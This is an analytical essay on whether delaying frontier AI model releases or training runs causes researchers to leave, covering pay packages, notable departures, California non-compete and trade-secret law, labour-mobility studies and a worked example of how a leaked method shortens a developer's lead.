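A developer that delays a release may also lose researchers, who can resign and start work at a rival within weeks. Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best of them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

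When a researcher leaves during a delay, the developer loses her skills, and her new employer may learn methods the developer had kept secret. But some researchers leave because they think their employer is moving too fast, and a delay may give them a reason to stay.

### Leaving a developer that waits

A researcher whose model stays unreleased has less to show for her work, because nobody outside the company can use the model and the company may also hold back the accompanying paper. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold some papers on generative AI for six months before publication, and that this worried researchers who depended on publishing for their careers. A training delay can also leave researchers without the computers they expected to use, although they can usually run smaller experiments.

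Pay may give them another reason to go. Developers pay senior researchers largely in shares that vest (become the employee's property) in instalments over several years. Suppose a researcher is due shares worth $8 million at today's price and expects the price to rise by half before she can sell them. If a long delay convinces her that the price will stay flat, her expected pay falls by $4 million, and a rival can hire her with a smaller offer than it would otherwise have needed. Anthropic's postponement of a training run had no such effect at first. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, though probably partly because of other news.

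The clearest case of researchers leaving because a company waited comes from Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build the language model LaMDA and wanted Google to let the public talk to it. Managers refused, and in 2021 the two left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Shazeer later complained that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Google brought both men back in 2024 through a deal that reportedly included $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology (Fortune, 2026). Shazeer left again in 2026, this time for OpenAI.

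The $2.7 billion also paid for a licence and for other members of the team, so it overstates the price of two researchers. Still, it is within the range of $1.3 billion to $4.0 billion in sales that Anthropic would lose in the earlier example of a three-month release delay. Losing ordinary numbers of staff would cost much less. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers, normally loses 10% of them a year, and loses them twice as fast during a three-month delay. It would have to replace 12 or 13 extra people. At $10 million each, that would cost about $125 million, or about a tenth of the lower estimate of lost sales. The cost could be much higher if one of them were as hard to replace as Shazeer.

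Google's staff losses in 2026 are harder to interpret. Jeff Dean left in August to start a company called Discovery Loop and took at least three prominent colleagues with him. At the time, the flagship version of Google's latest Gemini model was months late, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). The delay may have frustrated them, but departures may also have lengthened the delay, since Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had already left in June. VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta* gives another explanation, that organisational friction had begun to hinder new work. Investors disliked the departures, and Alphabet's shares fell by up to 7% in June after Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that they were leaving, according to Teleborsa's *Fuga di cervelli dall'intelligenza artificiale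 di Mountain View* (2026).

Companies that wait years before selling a model have lost important people too. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta about a year after the company began. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost seven people from late 2025 on, according to Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025*, a machine-compiled list of job moves reported in the press. Both companies were selling little or nothing, which may explain the departures, but the very large offers rivals were making to their staff would explain them just as well.

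A short delay might even postpone some resignations, because people who want to see a project through have a reason to stay until its release. The researcher Andrew Tulloch put off leaving Meta until it had launched its new open-weight models and its Muse assistant, according to Ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*.

### Pay and moves between developers

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set out to staff a new laboratory at Meta, largely with people from rivals. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few leaders had received offers of that size and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. Keenable lists 43 moves between leading AI companies from February 2025 to August 2026. Twelve of them were from OpenAI to Meta, including ten in June and July 2025. The list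 is rough and leaves out anyone too obscure to make the news.

OpenAI responded mostly with money. In August 2025 it promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses over two years, some worth millions of dollars. Later that year it stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Amodei argued that it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick that person.

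Some of the people Meta recruited with large pay packages didn't stay long. Ynet reports that Tulloch left within a year of accepting a package reported at $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed. Yu Jiahui, whom Zuckerberg had recruited with a package reportedly worth up to $100 million, left after 14 months, according to VietTimes. A developer therefore can't be sure that even pay this high will keep its staff through a delay.

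The most recent broad figures come from Zeki, a data company that tracks researchers and advanced engineers. Fortune (2026) published Zeki's count of how many people each developer hired for each one it lost.

| Developer | Period | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
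| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

These ratios depend on both retention and growth. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers that hires 200 in a year and loses 100 has a ratio of 2. A laboratory of 200 that hires 440 and loses 20 has a ratio of 22, even though both lost a tenth of their staff. Anthropic was growing very fast in 2025, so its high ratio doesn't prove its researchers were unusually loyal.

Retention rates would be better evidence, but the best-known ones are older and come from an investor, the venture capital firm SignalFire. In 2025 it estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. According to VietTimes, SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. If that figure compares numbers of people rather than rates, OpenAI's larger staff explains part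 of it.

The evidence of DeepMind's decline is more convincing because Zeki compared the company with itself over time. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* also reports that DeepMind's share of advanced research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Rivals opening offices and hiring there could explain much of that fall, even if DeepMind's staff were no unhappier than before.

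Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic was holding back Mythos from the public during this period, but that doesn't seem to have put these recruits off, perhaps because anyone who joined could use models that outsiders couldn't. A researcher who mainly wants to work with the best model can still do so during a release delay, but a training delay makes her wait too.

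### The letter of November 2023

Staff have far more power when they threaten to leave together. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees wrote to the directors, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. The board agreed to reinstate Altman within days.

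The threat was believable because Microsoft could offer computers as well as salaries, and already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770. About half of them had therefore been there for less than a year, and most of their shares had probably not vested. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. *Business Insider* later reported that many hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign.

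The letter concerned Altman's dismissal, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's staff opposed delays. But it suggests that if a board imposed a year's delay against the wishes of a popular chief executive, the executive could leave for a company with enough computers and much of the staff could follow. When the chief executive supports the delay, as Amodei did in November 2026, unhappy employees have no obvious leader to follow and mostly have to find new jobs individually.

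### Leaving a developer that moves too fast

Anthropic began with such a departure. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In late 2020 he and several colleagues resigned after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Some of the people who knew most about training large models were now competing with OpenAI. The departure may also have sped up the race that worried them, since it added another frontier developer.

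Researchers who leave a developer over safety often join a direct rival. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", according to Infobae's *Renuncias de directivos en OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026). By June 2026, more than 15 former key employees of OpenAI held important positions at Anthropic, seven of whom had worked on safety at OpenAI, according to VietTimes.

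However, observers can easily mistake an ordinary departure for a protest. Infobae counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of AI ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Both left while OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) reports that others left because of poor health, closed projects or new opportunities. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, publicly expressed confidence in the company when he left.

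Jacob Coxon's reasons are clearer. According to The State of AI, he joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and worked on pretraining. In September he resigned and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. He gave up shares that would have vested two months later, which makes his explanation easier to believe, although Ynet mentions sceptics who suspect personal reasons.

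| Who left | From and to | When | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Google to Character.AI | 2021 | Google would not release their chatbot |
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI to Anthropic | 2020–21 | Safety and the company's direction |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | May 2024 | Safety came second to products |
| Jeff Dean and colleagues | Google to Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Organisational friction |
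| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, no new employer reported | September 2026 | Competition weakened safety |
| Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code | Anthropic to OpenAI | November 2026 | None reported |

In the well-known cases, more people left over safety than over slow releases, but these cases probably exaggerate how often researchers leave because a developer is moving too fast. People who resign in protest want the public to know, while those who are bored by a delay or have a better offer have good reason to thank their colleagues and say little.

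To retain staff, a delay also has to address their concerns. Coxon objected to how developers build and control increasingly autonomous models, so he would have had little reason to stay if Anthropic had postponed selling a model but kept using it internally. Delaying training to work on alignment and security would come closer to what he wanted.

### What a departing researcher may take

While a developer keeps a model to itself, rivals can't query or copy it, so departing employees are one of the few ways its methods can get out. The main American developers do much of their research in California, where it is unusually easy for employees to leave for a rival. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after leaving. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership.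 In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to allow even narrow clauses for ordinary employees, and since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise clauses signed elsewhere.

English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Fortune (2025) reported that London-based DeepMind barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. A year is longer than most leads between American developers, so much of what a researcher knew would be out of date before a rival could use it. But researchers who do not want to wait a year before joining a rival have a reason to turn down a job at DeepMind.

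In California, developers have to rely mainly on trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished code, the mix of data used to train a model and the results of failed experiments can all qualify. An employer can sue a former employee who takes or reveals a secret, and can sue a rival that knowingly uses it.

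The law gives developers much less protection against what departing employees remember. Employees may take their general skills and experience anywhere, and it is hard to tell that experience apart from a trade secret. Suppose a researcher has spent a year finding out that one training method works on very large models and three others fail. Without copying a file, she could save her new employer several months by suggesting it try the successful method first, and her old employer might never find out. In some states, a judge can stop her from taking the job if she would inevitably use the secrets there, but California's courts have rejected that rule.

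Employers therefore have a stronger legal case when a departing employee has copied files. In February 2017 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber over about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had allegedly downloaded before he left Waymo. Uber settled a year later by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. The settlement came more than two years after the alleged downloads, too late to protect a lead of a few months.

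xAI's recent suits have had mixed results. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to get at their employer's secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets. She allowed xAI to file a new version.

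### What research on mobility has found

Economists have measured how non-compete clauses affect ordinary engineers and inventors. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used monthly government surveys from 1994 to 2001 to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, which suggests that the state's refusal to enforce non-competes contributed. But Californians in other industries didn't move unusually often, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

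Changes in the law give better evidence. Michigan began to allow non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors and compared Michigan with states that still banned the clauses. It found that inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, and specialists in narrow fields about 16% less likely. Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) estimated that mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

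Employees who change companies bring ideas with them. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Singh and Agrawal compared patents by inventors who changed employers with similar patents by inventors who stayed. After a move, the new employer's use of the recruit's earlier inventions, measured by patent citations, rose by about 219%. The recruits' own use of those inventions accounted for nearly half of the increase, so much of the knowledge stayed with one person for years instead of spreading through the company.

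*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) is the oldest of these studies and the only one to measure how quickly rivals learn about a company's new technology. The 100 American companies Mansfield surveyed reported that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

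AI methods probably leak in less than a year; if they took that long, departures would hardly affect a lead of three or six months. An AI researcher can describe a method in an afternoon, and a rival with enough computers can test it the next day, whereas many of Mansfield's companies had to build factories. But the rival may have to wait for its next large training run to get the full benefit.

The effects of non-compete clauses are also a poor guide to leaks, because one departure may be enough. If n people know a method and each has a probability p of joining a rival during the delay, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes is

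1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 5% over six months. If 20 people know the method, the chance of at least one such departure is 64%. Michigan's 8% fall in mobility would reduce it only to about 61%. If the developer tells only five people, the chance falls to 23%.

Limiting knowledge of methods to small groups therefore protects a lead better than an average non-compete clause would. Anthropic plans to do more of its research in restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur. But secrecy inside a company slows research, since colleagues can't improve or correct work they aren't allowed to see, and it may annoy researchers who value open discussion.

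### A six-month lead with a leak

An invented example shows how much a departure could matter. Developer A finishes a model on 1 January and holds it back. Rival B would match the model on 1 July if it received no help. On 1 March one of A's researchers joins B and brings a method that halves the work B still has to do. The example assumes that

- B works at a steady pace, so it has four months of work left on 1 March;
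- B can use the method immediately and releases its model as soon as it is ready;
- B learns nothing else from A, even after A releases the model;
- A has no newer model to sell.

With the method, B needs two more months instead of four and catches up on 1 May. In general, B catches up after

t + (1 − s) × (L − t)

where L is the original lead, t is the time until the leak, and s is the share of the remaining work that the leak saves. In this case that is 2 + 0.5 × 4, or four months. The table also includes a less useful method that saves a quarter of the work.

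| A's delay | A's time alone on the market, no leak | Leak saves a quarter of the work | Leak saves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | None | None; B is first by 1 month | None; B is first by 2 months |

The more useful leak shortens A's lead by two months, whether or not A releases its model. If A had released the model on 1 January, it would have had four months alone on the market instead of six. The leak is a cost of waiting only if the delay caused the researcher to leave. Either way, it reduces how long A can safely wait, and A may not know about it until B's model appears.

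A shorter lead is easier to lose. If A's lead is three months and a method that saves half the remaining work leaks after one month, the lead shrinks to two months. A six-week delay then uses up three-quarters of the lead instead of half.

A leak of a developer's training methods could do more damage during a training delay, because a rival might be able to use them first. Suppose a researcher who knew the plan for Anthropic's next model had left for a rival in November, just after Anthropic postponed the training run. If the rival had the computers ready, it could have started training with some of Anthropic's methods weeks before Anthropic did.

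The example leaves out two benefits of waiting. A can use its new model for research in the meantime, and B can't imitate a model that A hasn't released. If A expects rivals to learn more from its product than from its former employees, A protects its lead better by waiting.

### Staff who want a slower pace

Researchers who can easily leave can also push executives to be more careful. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

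Safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic says its employees hold special shares with limited voting rights, but the threat to resign probably matters more from day to day. A developer that overrides its safety researchers risks losing them, and they would take their knowledge with them just as other departing employees would.

This pressure has limits. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which many of these employees signed, did not ask any company to slow down immediately. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi interprets as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent. Executives also had other reasons to become more cautious, including accidents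 and a growing political backlash.

A reputation for safety can help with hiring too. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. thezvi likes this effect but points out that candidates have a reason to give safety as their motive whether or not it was decisive, because they know Anthropic looks for people who share its values. Anthropic has also offered recruits a successful product, powerful models and fast-rising shares, and nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of its reputation for safety.

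The same reputation also puts Anthropic at risk of losing staff, because a company that recruits people with promises of caution can expect some of them to leave if it never slows down. In the months before its November announcement, Nolan reports, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and on the day it listed its shares more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Coxon spoke at the protest. Amodei did not say that he had postponed the training run to satisfy these critics, and the company may well have decided before most of them spoke up.

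Delays also change what staff work on. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This gives people useful work while a training run is on hold, and may keep some who would otherwise grow impatient and leave.

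The transfers may also slow Anthropic down for much longer than six weeks. Amodei described the first of them as indefinite, so the teams that build models could remain smaller after training begins in January. For that reason, RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, counts the transfers as a separate sacrifice. Some of the people who moved may also miss their old work. An engineer who joined Anthropic to train the largest models could find a similar job at a rival within days.

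Anthropic's employees may have less financial reason to stay now that the company has listed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted in advance that a listing could let staff sell shares they had earned, which gave anyone waiting to sell a reason to stay until then. But Dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026) reported on 5 November, two weeks before the listing, that Cat Wu had left for OpenAI. If resignations at Anthropic rise in early 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the cause is the training delay or the new freedom to sell.

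No known study isolates the effect of a release delay on departures. Researchers could compare resignations at a developer before and during a delay with those at its rivals over the same months, but they would need exact dates that companies often keep private. The available evidence suggests that few researchers leave over a safety delay of a few weeks, and that such a delay may help a developer keep those who worry about its pace, especially if they can still use the best model and see that the time is used well. A delay of a year or more is riskier. Google lost two of the people behind LaMDA while it hesitated, and over that long even a small group of researchers is likely to lose someone who knows how the model works.
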